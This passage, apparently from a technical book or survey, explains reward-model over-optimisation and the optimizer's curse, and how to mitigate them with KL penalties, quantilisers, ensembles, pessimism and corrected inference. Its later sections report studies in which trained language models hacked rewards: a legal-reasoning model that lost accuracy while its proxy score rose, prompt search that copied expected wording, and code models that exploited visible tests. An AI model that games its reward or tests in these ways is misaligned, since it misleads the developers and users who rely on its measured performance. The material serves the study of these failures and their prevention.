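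Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested a similar flaw on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the ratings match true quality except among the most highly rated answers, where a higher rating meant lower quality. When they selected the highest-rated of n answers, true quality eventually fell as n grew. If the flaw affects only the top 5% of answers, a randomly chosen answer has a 5% chance of being affected, but the highest-rated of 50 has a 92% chance. The reward model would therefore be right about 95% of answers in a random check, but wrong about nearly all the answers users would see.

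### Reinforcement learning and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that it produces highly rated answers without having to sample many. Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, when the ratings come from a model of human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a loop with four steps:

1. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
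2. The reward model rates each answer.
3. A frozen copy of the original language model supplies a penalty, which grows as the trained model's answers become less typical of the original.
4. The training procedure adjusts the language model to make answers with high scores more likely and answers with low scores less likely.

Each new round of reinforcement learning starts from the model as adjusted in the previous round, so after many rounds the model may routinely give answers that the original would almost never have given. Best-of-n, by contrast, can select only from answers the original model writes.

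The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the original model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it with probability P(x), the divergence is

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that has not changed has a divergence of zero. One that used to give two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time has moved by 0.37 nats.

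If training maximises the average rating minus λ times the divergence, the ideal result is a model that gives each answer with probability proportional to

Q(x) e^(rating/λ).

A smaller λ weakens the penalty, so training optimises more strongly against the learned predictor. In the three-answer example, the trained model would give the bad answer 9% of the time if λ were 0.1 and 86% of the time if λ were 0.02.

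Best-of-n also moves the distribution of answers, by at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 0.64 nats for the best of 4, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Many papers treated it as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper limit. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. However many samples someone takes, selection can at most make the better answer certain, a shift of 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to repeat an answer in n attempts, as is usual for long answers.

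### The over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, measured how true quality changes as optimisation against a learned reward model gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its ratings, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and then optimised for the smaller models' ratings while tracking the gold score.

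Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

d(α − βd),

measured from the original model's average. The constant α describes how quickly the search helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers sampled (n) | True score |
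|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

(The sample sizes are approximate and assume that the formula for best-of-n divergence is exact.)

With these constants, someone using best-of-n would run out of computing power long before losing all the benefit. Going from 147 samples to 22,000 would still be wasteful, because it uses 150 times as much computing power and leaves the true score unchanged.

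Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted better:

d(α − β log d).

This curve turns down more gradually. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, it peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. Gao and colleagues note that it can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

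Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so developers could search harder against them before quality fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger didn't change how much search it took to reach the peak gold score. A larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less from the search, but the gap between its predicted and gold scores was almost the same as a smaller model's.

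Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Changes to a model that are unrelated to the ratings, such as adopting a different spelling, also add to the divergence.

### Why the true score falls

The optimizer's curse explains why selected answers are worse than their ratings suggest, but not why searching through more answers makes the selected ones worse. Suppose each rating is the true quality plus an independent error, and both quality and error follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of 30 answers then has an average rating of 2.9 and an average quality of 1.4. The best-rated of 60,000 has an average rating of 6.0 and an average quality of 3.0. The larger search roughly doubles the gap between rating and quality, but it also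 roughly doubles the quality of the selected answer.

Gao and colleagues derive this result from the same formula that Smith and Winkler use for shrinkage and conclude that the downturn must have another cause. They attribute it mainly to answers that are unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rating longer answers higher well after the extra length stops helping readers.

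According to Khalaf and colleagues, as the search gets harder the true score may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They also state a theorem that the true score can have at most one turning point under best-of-n, but this can't hold for every pattern of errors. Suppose the only good answers are those the reward model ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. The chance of selecting a good answer would be 40% with one sample, 60% with three, 1% with 100 and nearly 100% with 100,000. A developer who finds a peak therefore can't be certain that it is the highest one.

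#### Heavy-tailed errors

The effect of optimising against a learned predictor depends heavily on how common its very large errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, whereas bell curves have light tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors have heavy tails, a model can achieve arbitrarily high ratings while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and giving answers no better than the original's.

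Suppose the error in a rating is independent of true quality and exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. About one answer in a million then has an error above 1,000. If training makes these answers appear 1% of the time, the average rating rises by at least 10 (1% of 1,000), while average true quality stays the same. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08 nats, because 99% of the model's behaviour is unchanged.

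Rarer, larger errors can raise the average rating by the same amount with even less KL divergence. Answers with errors above a million raise the average by 10 if they appear once in 100,000 times, which adds only 0.00015 nats. A KL penalty therefore does little to prevent the model from exploiting these errors. Under a bell curve, by contrast, an error of 1,000 standard deviations is so improbable that producing one 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

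Kwa and colleagues also prove that the ideal trained model's quality grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and that quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. The ratings of 16,000 answers written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Ratings of random text were harder to interpret but were also consistent with light tails. The researchers then searched for strings of text with extreme ratings. If a chat model had produced the best of these strings 1% of the time, it would have moved 13 nats from its original behaviour and raised its average rating by less than 0.03, which was too little to justify the penalty.

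This is decent evidence that those two reward models didn't have the worst kind of error in 2024. It doesn't show that quality would keep improving, because the reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say real errors don't seem to be. In the three-answer example, no error is larger than 0.4, so the tails couldn't be lighter, but quality still collapses because the one large positive error belongs to the worst answer.

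#### Correlation that disappears

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a proxy because it seems to work for the behaviour they have in mind. They call a measure a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations that arise under a base policy, an ordinary way of acting such as normal human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy.

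One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a system trained to maximise average speed made the self-driving cars stop on the slip roads and block them. Traffic on the motorway then moved so fast that the average rose, even though the cars behind the blockage never arrived.

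Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five settings they tried. The scores below are true rewards, so higher is better, but the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Proxy | Base policy | After optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Average speed | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out political costs | −12.3 | −29.6 |
| Insulin dosing | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 |
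| Chatbot answers | Small reward model in place of a larger one | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Watering tomatoes in a toy world | Also rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.9 | 2.4 |

These results come from training without any penalty for moving away from the base policy, so they show how much damage an unrestricted search can do rather than what a careful developer should expect. Checking the proxy on past data gave little protection because the correlation, though real in every case, came from situations that the trained system no longer produced. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the harm, which is tighter when the correlation is stronger and when the system has moved less from the base policy.

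The definition leaves out some failures. In the best-of-n example, choosing from 10 answers is worse than choosing from four but still better than not choosing. That isn't reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but Khalaf and colleagues would count it because they measure the decline from the peak.

### Game values and new molecules

Researchers met the same problem in other parts of machine learning. Q-learning updates its estimate of each action's value with the rule

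new estimate = old estimate + η(reward + γ × highest estimate at the next step − old estimate),

where η sets the size of each adjustment and γ is the weight on future rewards. The rule takes the highest of several noisy estimates as the value of the next step, so that value tends to be too high. The error then passes into the estimate for the current step, and from there to earlier ones.

Hado van Hasselt demonstrated this with roulette in *Double Q-learning* (2010). His simulated player could place any of 170 bets, each of which loses about 5 cents per dollar on average, or walk away at no gain or loss. After 100,000 rounds of updates, standard Q-learning valued every bet at more than $20, so the best choice, walking away, looked like the worst. Most of the $20 came from feeding each overestimate into the next, since a single choice between noisy estimates would have overstated the value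 of a one-dollar bet much less.

Chemists use learned predictors to design molecules. A program proposes a molecule, a model predicts whether it will act on a biological target, and the program changes the molecule to raise the prediction. In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization* (2019), Philipp Renz and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate predictor on each half. They used one to guide the design and the other only as a check. Both had learned the same task from the same kind of data, but the guiding predictor's scores rose well above the checking predictor's because the program was partly optimising for quirks of the guiding predictor.

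Maxime Langevin and colleagues disputed part of this explanation in *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules* (2022). They found that the two predictors already disagreed about highly rated molecules in the original data, so much of the gap existed before any optimisation. If so, the case is closer to the ordinary optimizer's curse than to a search that makes the predictor unreliable. Telling the two apart for certain would require making and testing the molecules.

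### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since found over-optimisation with larger models and other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The problem persists in these methods because the comparisons are still an imperfect guide to quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. It reports that quality can begin to decline in direct training before the model has seen all the data once.

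The most thorough recent measurement is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated OpenAI's design with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. OpenAI's researchers had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

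√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain. Searching harder is useful only while there is enough data to support it, and more data is useful only if the search is hard enough to exploit it.

They also prove an upper limit for a simplified model in which true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain can't exceed

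σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.6σ, however hard the search. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.2σ.

The square-root formula explained 95–99% of the variation in the best score achieved at each amount of data. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model when the comparisons contained random errors, so the evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger than for this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, but they didn't train a language model on the ratings or use human judges.

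Training against a cruder proxy can do damage much sooner. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained in legal reasoning by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points, as it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Over the same training, its answers became longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon.

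Accuracy began to decline early, falling from 50% to 33% on a smaller test of 84 questions between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, while the proxy score rose. The recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01. Going by OpenAI's curves, almost nothing should go wrong at so small a divergence, but the recorded figure may not be comparable with OpenAI's, because training software often reports the divergence per word fragment instead of per answer. The constants in such curves apply to one proxy and one set-up, so a developer can't use them to decide when to stop training with another.

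Searching over prompts can have the same effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2026 experiment in which an automatic search rewrote the instructions given to a model that looked for defects. One change raised the measured agreement between the model's explanations and the reference ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to copy the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

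### Which distortions carry over

Choosing the wrong target matters at least as much in machine learning as it does for the flood agency. A reward model that predicted human ratings perfectly would still lead to bad answers if raters preferred answers that only looked right. Most of the experiments on language models can't detect this problem because they treat a larger reward model's ratings as the truth, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Real training may therefore go wrong earlier than in their experiments.

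The confusion between correlation and causation carries over too. If informative answers tend to be long, length will predict quality in the comparisons. Training can then make answers longer without making them more informative, just as building a barrier doesn't improve a valley's drainage. Most details of decision markets don't carry over, since reward models don't involve bets or refunds.

Reward models don't normally steer people towards predictable options either, because ordinary training doesn't reward them for getting people to choose answers that are easy to rate. That could change if developers kept whichever reward models best predicted the ratings of answers those models had helped to select, much as the agency may keep the consultants whose advice leads to predictable programmes.

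Forecasts that change their own outcomes have only a partial counterpart in machine learning. Rating an answer doesn't change its quality, but optimising for the ratings changes which answers the language model gives. A reward model that was accurate for the old answers may therefore be inaccurate for the new ones. Retraining it on the new answers resembles the newspaper correcting its bank forecasts each month. The survey reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

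The optimizer's curse applies most directly here, and the larger search makes it worse. Without a penalty, the search favours answers whose reward-model scores are most uncertain, since those are likely to include the largest overestimates. This is the opposite of the bias towards predictable options that comes from minimising the chance of disaster or paying a forecaster for accuracy. A strong KL penalty reverses the preference for uncertain answers by keeping the language model close to its original answers, but it also makes the model pass over unusual answers that really are better.

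## Limiting the search and checking the choice

A developer who knows that a reward model makes mistakes, but not where, can limit the harm by searching less or by staying close to familiar kinds of answer. Either limit will also rule out some answers that really are better. Anyone who chooses by forecast, including a developer or a flood agency, can then check the choice against results.

### Penalties and early stopping

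The usual restraint in machine learning is the KL penalty, which keeps a trained model close to its original behaviour. The penalty gives little protection if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, points out that a penalty for unusual behaviour can also fail if the system always takes the option with the best penalised score. Suppose engineers build a certain design in one valley in 1,000, and a hidden flaw costs £10 million each time. The flaw then costs them an average of £10,000 per valley. If that design had the best penalised score, the system would build it in every valley and lose £10 million in each.

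Another approach is to stop the search before it does harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the weights give the direction in which reward rises fastest. At first, training moves the policy almost straight in the direction in which the proxy reward rises fastest. But frequencies can't fall below zero, so the policy eventually reaches a limit and has to turn.

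Suppose the developer knows that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If a policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward's direction may be as large as φ + θ, and the true reward could fall once this angle exceeds 90°. Training therefore stops when φ reaches 90° − θ. If θ is 30°, that happens at 60°, where each step raises the proxy half as much as a step of the same length directly along the proxy's direction.

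Karwowski and colleagues simulated about 30,000 combinations of small problems and proxies, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. With the correct θ, the stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of problem. The loss is large because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most would keep rising. If the developer's θ is too small, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

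A developer who can measure true quality for some answers can use them to look for the peak. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses a sample of answers with both predicted and true ratings to find the best number of answers to generate. In the earlier example with good, mediocre and bad answers, it would choose four, where average quality peaks at 0.84. They also tested a softer rule that picks among the generated answers at random, with higher-rated answers more likely to be picked. When the reward model was wrong about the top 5% of answers, the softer rule, suitably tuned, improved true quality by about 10% with around 50 or more answers. Both methods rely on accurate true ratings, and HedgeTune also assumes that quality has only one peak.

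### Quantilisers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, a restraint with a simpler guarantee. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people normally do, ranks those actions by forecast, and draws one at random from a chosen top share. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gave the main result in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser that draws from the top 10% has an expected harm no more than 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% no more than 100 times.

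Drawing at random from the top share q of actions, ranked by forecast, makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If no action's harm is below zero, the expected harm can rise by at most the same factor. This holds even if the forecasts are badly wrong and nobody knows which actions are harmful.

In the three-answer example, the trusted distribution is the original language model, which gives the bad answer 2% of the time. The reward model ranks that answer highest.

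| Share drawn from (q) | Chance of the bad answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

Drawing from the top half does better than best-of-n sampling, whose best result was 0.84. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it can make any answer at most n times as likely, but Taylor proved that a quantiliser gets the highest average forecast for a given limit on how many times as likely an answer can become.

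The guarantee is weak if the trusted distribution is itself risky. If people cause a disaster one time in 100, every action in the top 1% could be a disaster. The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. A system that makes ten separate choices, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

The guarantee also assumes that the forecast may leave out costs but not large benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that if the omitted benefits can also be unlimited, only copying the trusted distribution comes with a guarantee. People's usual behaviour might be acceptable only because rare, very good actions make up for common harmful ones, and a quantiliser could drop those good actions.

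Carey tested quantilisers on three simple games with flawed proxies. In all three, they did better than systems trained to maximise the proxy, but they did clearly better than systems that imitated human players in only one. In the game where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilisers only approximated the theoretical version, because they learned from a limited number of recorded games.

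### Ensembles

Developers can also combine several reward models, in what is called an ensemble, so that one model's mistakes matter less. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their average rating has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) use this variance, v, to bound how far the average rating of the highest-rated of K answers can exceed that answer's true quality. If the errors follow a bell curve and average zero for each prompt, the expected excess is at most √(2v log K). The table applies their formulas to five models whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1.

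| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average's error | Limit on excess for best of 100 | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 2.91 | 0.08 |

(Disagreement is the variance of the five ratings around their own average. The limit for a single model is 3.03.)

Adding more models helps less than it seems when their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, an unlimited number of models would be only as good as two with independent errors. Disagreement between models is also a poor warning sign, because it is lowest when they share nearly all their errors.

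Afrin and Shihab prove that ratings alone can't reveal an error that all the reward models share. Suppose every model adds one point for a flattering opening. The ratings would be the same if flattering openings really made answers one point better, so a developer needs an outside measure of quality to tell the two cases apart.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation. The ensembles worked better when their models had differed since the first stage of training, on general text, than when the models differed only in the later stage, on human preferences. But some forms of over-optimisation remained in every ensemble because all the models made similar errors.

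### Pessimism

Averaging several forecasts still treats an uncertain option like a well-understood one with the same average. Pessimism means ranking options by a cautious lower estimate,

F(a) − kσ(a),

where σ(a) is the standard deviation of the forecast's error and k sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the flood agency expects a pumping station to be worth £10 million, with a standard deviation of £1 million, and a tidal lagoon to be worth £12 million, with a standard deviation of £3 million. With k at 1.5, the pumping station scores 8.5 and the lagoon 7.5, so the agency builds the pumping station.

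Pessimism therefore favours predictable options by design. Any k above 1 would rank the pumping station above the lagoon, and with k at 1.5, a programme certain to be worth £8 million would also rank above the lagoon. If the agency has already shrunk its estimates correctly, choosing the pumping station costs it £2 million on average. If the errors are also independent and follow bell curves, the lagoon is the better programme 74% of the time.

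The penalty is more useful when the agency hasn't corrected its estimates for luck. In the earlier floodgate example, a lucky design with no failures in 20 trials usually beat the best design, which had about 50 failures in 1,000. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 14% for the lucky design and about 6% for the best design, so an agency that ranks designs by this limit chooses the best one.

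With an ensemble, the developer can choose how much weight to give the lowest ratings. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are versions of one formula,

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E averages over the models' ratings r, and a smaller β means more caution. Suppose eight of ten models rate an answer at 10 and two rate it at 0. With a very large β, the score is the average, 8. With β at 5 it is 5.9, and as β approaches zero it falls to the lowest rating, 0.

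A common shortcut is to subtract the variance divided by 2β from the average. This equals the full formula when uncertainty follows a bell curve, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Here the variance is 16, so with β at 0.5 the shortcut gives −8, lower than any of the ten ratings. Hahami and colleagues warn that the penalty is useful only if the spread of ratings reflects how wrong they are likely to be. With five models, the variance estimate itself has a typical error of about 71%.

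#### What pessimism guarantees

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a guarantee for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from fixed records and can't try anything new. For a single choice, the proof takes one line. Suppose every forecast is within a margin Γ(a) of the option's true value. Let *a* be the option with the highest F − Γ, and *b* the option that is really best. Then

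V(a) ≥ F(a) − Γ(a) ≥ F(b) − Γ(b) ≥ V(b) − 2Γ(b).

The chosen option is therefore worse than the best one by at most twice the best option's margin. This limit doesn't depend on the other options' margins, so a lucky result from an option tried only once can't increase the possible loss. For decisions with several steps, the limit is twice the expected sum of the margins along the best policy's path.

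The guarantee is of little use if the records barely cover the best option. With margins of 1.5 standard deviations, the pumping station could be worth as little as £8.5 million and the lagoon as much as £16.5 million, so the agency could lose up to £8 million by building the pumping station. The margins must also hold for every option at once, so an agency comparing many options needs wider margins than it would for one. And the guarantee covers only the value that the records measure, so it doesn't account for fish if the records leave them out.

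Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested pessimism on best-of-n sampling. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal response to typical answers. If the network reproduces that response badly for a new answer, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtracted a penalty from its rating. A language model with 3 billion parameters generated up to 512 answers to each question. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct when it was chosen from all 512.

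| Questions | Rating alone | Rating minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped in all three tests, but on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. Yu and colleagues had trained the penalty only on school mathematics, so these results show that it also worked on unfamiliar questions. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the highest-rated of 1,000 answers was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

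With ratings alone, accuracy on the three tests peaked at 79.3%, 11.5% and 17.3% before it fell. On the two harder tests, stopping at the peak would have given higher accuracy than subtracting the penalty at 512 answers. But a developer would need correct answers to some of the questions to find the peak, whereas the penalty requires only typical questions and answers.

### Optimism when choices repeat

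Someone who will face many similar choices, and will see how each one turns out, has a reason to favor uncertain options instead of penalizing them. Jin and colleagues note that their penalty is the usual bonus for exploration with its sign reversed. Adding 1.5 standard deviations to each estimate would give the pumping station 11.5 and the lagoon 16.5, so this person would build the lagoon.

Optimism about an uncertain option can be worthwhile even when that option has the lower estimate. Suppose the agency has 100 similar valleys, and a pumping station is worth £10 million in each. A lagoon is worth £9 million on average, with a standard deviation of £3 million, but building one would reveal what all of them are worth. The first lagoon loses the agency £1 million on average compared with a pumping station. The agency can then build whichever is better in the other 99 valleys, for an average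 gain of £0.76 million each, or about £75 million in total.

An optimist who overrates an option will discover the mistake by trying it, but a pessimist who underrates one won't try it, so that mistake can last indefinitely. Optimism is still a poor rule if a single failure would be disastrous or if results take decades to appear.

Favoring uncertain options is also a poor rule when using a fixed reward model to choose answers, because the developer learns nothing from choosing an answer with an uncertain rating unless somebody checks its quality. If people rate new answers after each round of training, having them rate some of the uncertain ones can expose the reward model's mistakes.

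### Recording forecasts and checking a random sample

Decision makers should check whether their choices work, whatever limits they use. Before choosing, they should record every option's forecast and margin of error, along with the rule for choosing. They can then use the record to see whether anyone later dropped an option or changed a forecast, and how many options there were, which affects how much disappointment to expect. They should then compare the forecasts with results, because even a complete record can contain bad forecasts.

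Suppose an agency considers 1,000 small flood projects, half of a familiar kind and half of an unfamiliar kind, and measures value in millions of pounds relative to the average project. True values and forecast errors vary as much as they did in the earlier example, with familiar projects matching the reliable group and unfamiliar projects matching the noisy group. The agency funds every project with a forecast above 1.5, plus 20 projects drawn at random from the whole list. It should expect the following averages.

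| Group | Projects | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chosen projects | 171 | 2.62 | 0.84 |
| Chosen, familiar | 45 | 2.02 | 1.61 |
| Chosen, unfamiliar | 126 | 2.84 | 0.57 |
| Random sample | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The chosen projects fall short of their forecasts by 1.78 on average, while the random sample has no average shortfall. The forecasts are right on average, so selection causes the shortfall. If both groups had fallen short by about 1.8, the agency would have concluded that its forecasts were too high in general, perhaps because its forecasters were too hopeful or because past projects had gone to lucky valleys. A sample of 20 is large enough to distinguish these cases because the standard error of its average shortfall is only about 0.33.

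The random sample can also catch a forecaster who steers the agency away from good options by underrating them, because some of those options will be in the sample and will do better than forecast. However, random projects would be worth less than chosen ones, so the agency would lose about £17 million if the 20 random projects replaced 20 chosen ones.

Comparing forecasts with results can't show that the agency forecast the wrong thing, because a perfect forecast of failure rates would pass even if the agency should have forecast something else. The comparison also requires a lot of data when events are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 4% and 6%, the agency would need about 1,900 projects of each kind.

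### Re-estimating the winner

The agency can correct for luck in a single choice by collecting new data on the option it chose. If a floodgate with no failures in 20 trials really fails 10% of the time, another 100 trials will produce about 10 failures. The agency should base its new estimate on the new trials alone. Pooling them with the old ones would give about 8.3%, which is too low because the agency chose the gate partly for its results in the old trials.

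When new data are too expensive, statisticians can adjust the original estimate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that this interval is unreliable for an option chosen because its estimate was the highest. If ten options are equally good, the chosen option's interval contains the true value only 78% of the time, and with 50 options, only 28% of the time.

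Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed a correction in "Inference on Winners" (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024). For each possible true value of the winning option, they calculate how its estimates would be distributed in the cases where it wins. The corrected estimate is the true value for which half of those estimates would be higher than the one observed. The table shows corrected estimates when the winner's original estimate is 3 and every estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1.

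| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate for the winner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 | −4.5 to 4.8 |
| 2.9 | −3.8 | −34 to 4.0 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction. When the top forecasts are close, however, the interval becomes too wide to be useful, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that it can even be infinitely long. Andrews and his co-authors therefore proposed a hybrid method that also uses wider intervals, which have a high probability of covering every option's true value at once. With ten options, intervals that do this 99.5% of the time extend about 3.5 on either side, so the hybrid interval for this winner could not go below about −0.5.

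The hybrid method gives up part of the original guarantee. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that its intervals are right 95% of the time on average over whichever option wins, but not necessarily for each particular winner. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) illustrates why this matters with a drug trial. If drug A wins and someone wants to know how well it works, they need a guarantee for the cases in which drug A wins. A guarantee averaged over all possible winners is enough only for questions about the winning treatment, whichever it is. The hybrid method also assumes that errors follow bell curves with correlations that are known or can be estimated, as *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes.

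New data and a corrected interval don't show whether a rejected option was better, nor do they reveal faults that the old and new data share. For example, if only well-drained valleys build barriers, data on more of those valleys will make the misleading figure more precise.

### Looking for over-represented options

The agency can also check whether its rule favours predictable or unpredictable options. Half of the 1,000 projects are unfamiliar, but they make up 126 of the 171 chosen, or 74%. Chance would almost never produce such a large imbalance. An excess of unfamiliar projects suggests that the agency is ranking raw estimates, or that refunds have inflated prices in a decision market. An excess of familiar ones could come from pessimism, a low threshold for failure or a forecaster who prefers predictable outcomes.

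Correct shrinkage also favours familiar projects, so an imbalance doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. A better test is to compare the average results of familiar and unfamiliar projects that only just qualified. With a cut-off of 1.5 on raw forecasts, familiar projects at the cut-off are worth 1.2 on average and unfamiliar ones 0.3, so the agency would do better with a lower cut-off for familiar projects and a higher one for unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds did equally well at the cut-off, changing the mix slightly would gain nothing.

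This check depends on sorting projects by reliability before the results come in. It misses uncertainty that nobody has recognised and targets that are wrong for both kinds of project.

### Measuring something the search did not optimise

The remaining check is to measure an outcome that matters but played no part in the choice. For example, a flood agency that chose programmes by their failure rates could test water quality and count fish. This check is the most likely to reveal a badly chosen target, which the others can miss.

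*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reward depends on only part of a language model's answer. The model has to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, producing 12 digits that are all 1s or 2s. Training rewards the model if the last two digits are right, while the researchers separately record whether all 12 are right. A model that learned only the last pair and guessed the rest would earn the full reward every time but get all 12 digits right only about once in 1,000 tries. Researchers who looked only at the reward couldn't distinguish it from a model that had learned the whole task.

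The same gap appears in programming. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to exploit flawed scoring in a number puzzle then wrote programs for unrelated problems. Between 5% and 40% of the programs that passed the visible tests showed signs of exploiting those tests.

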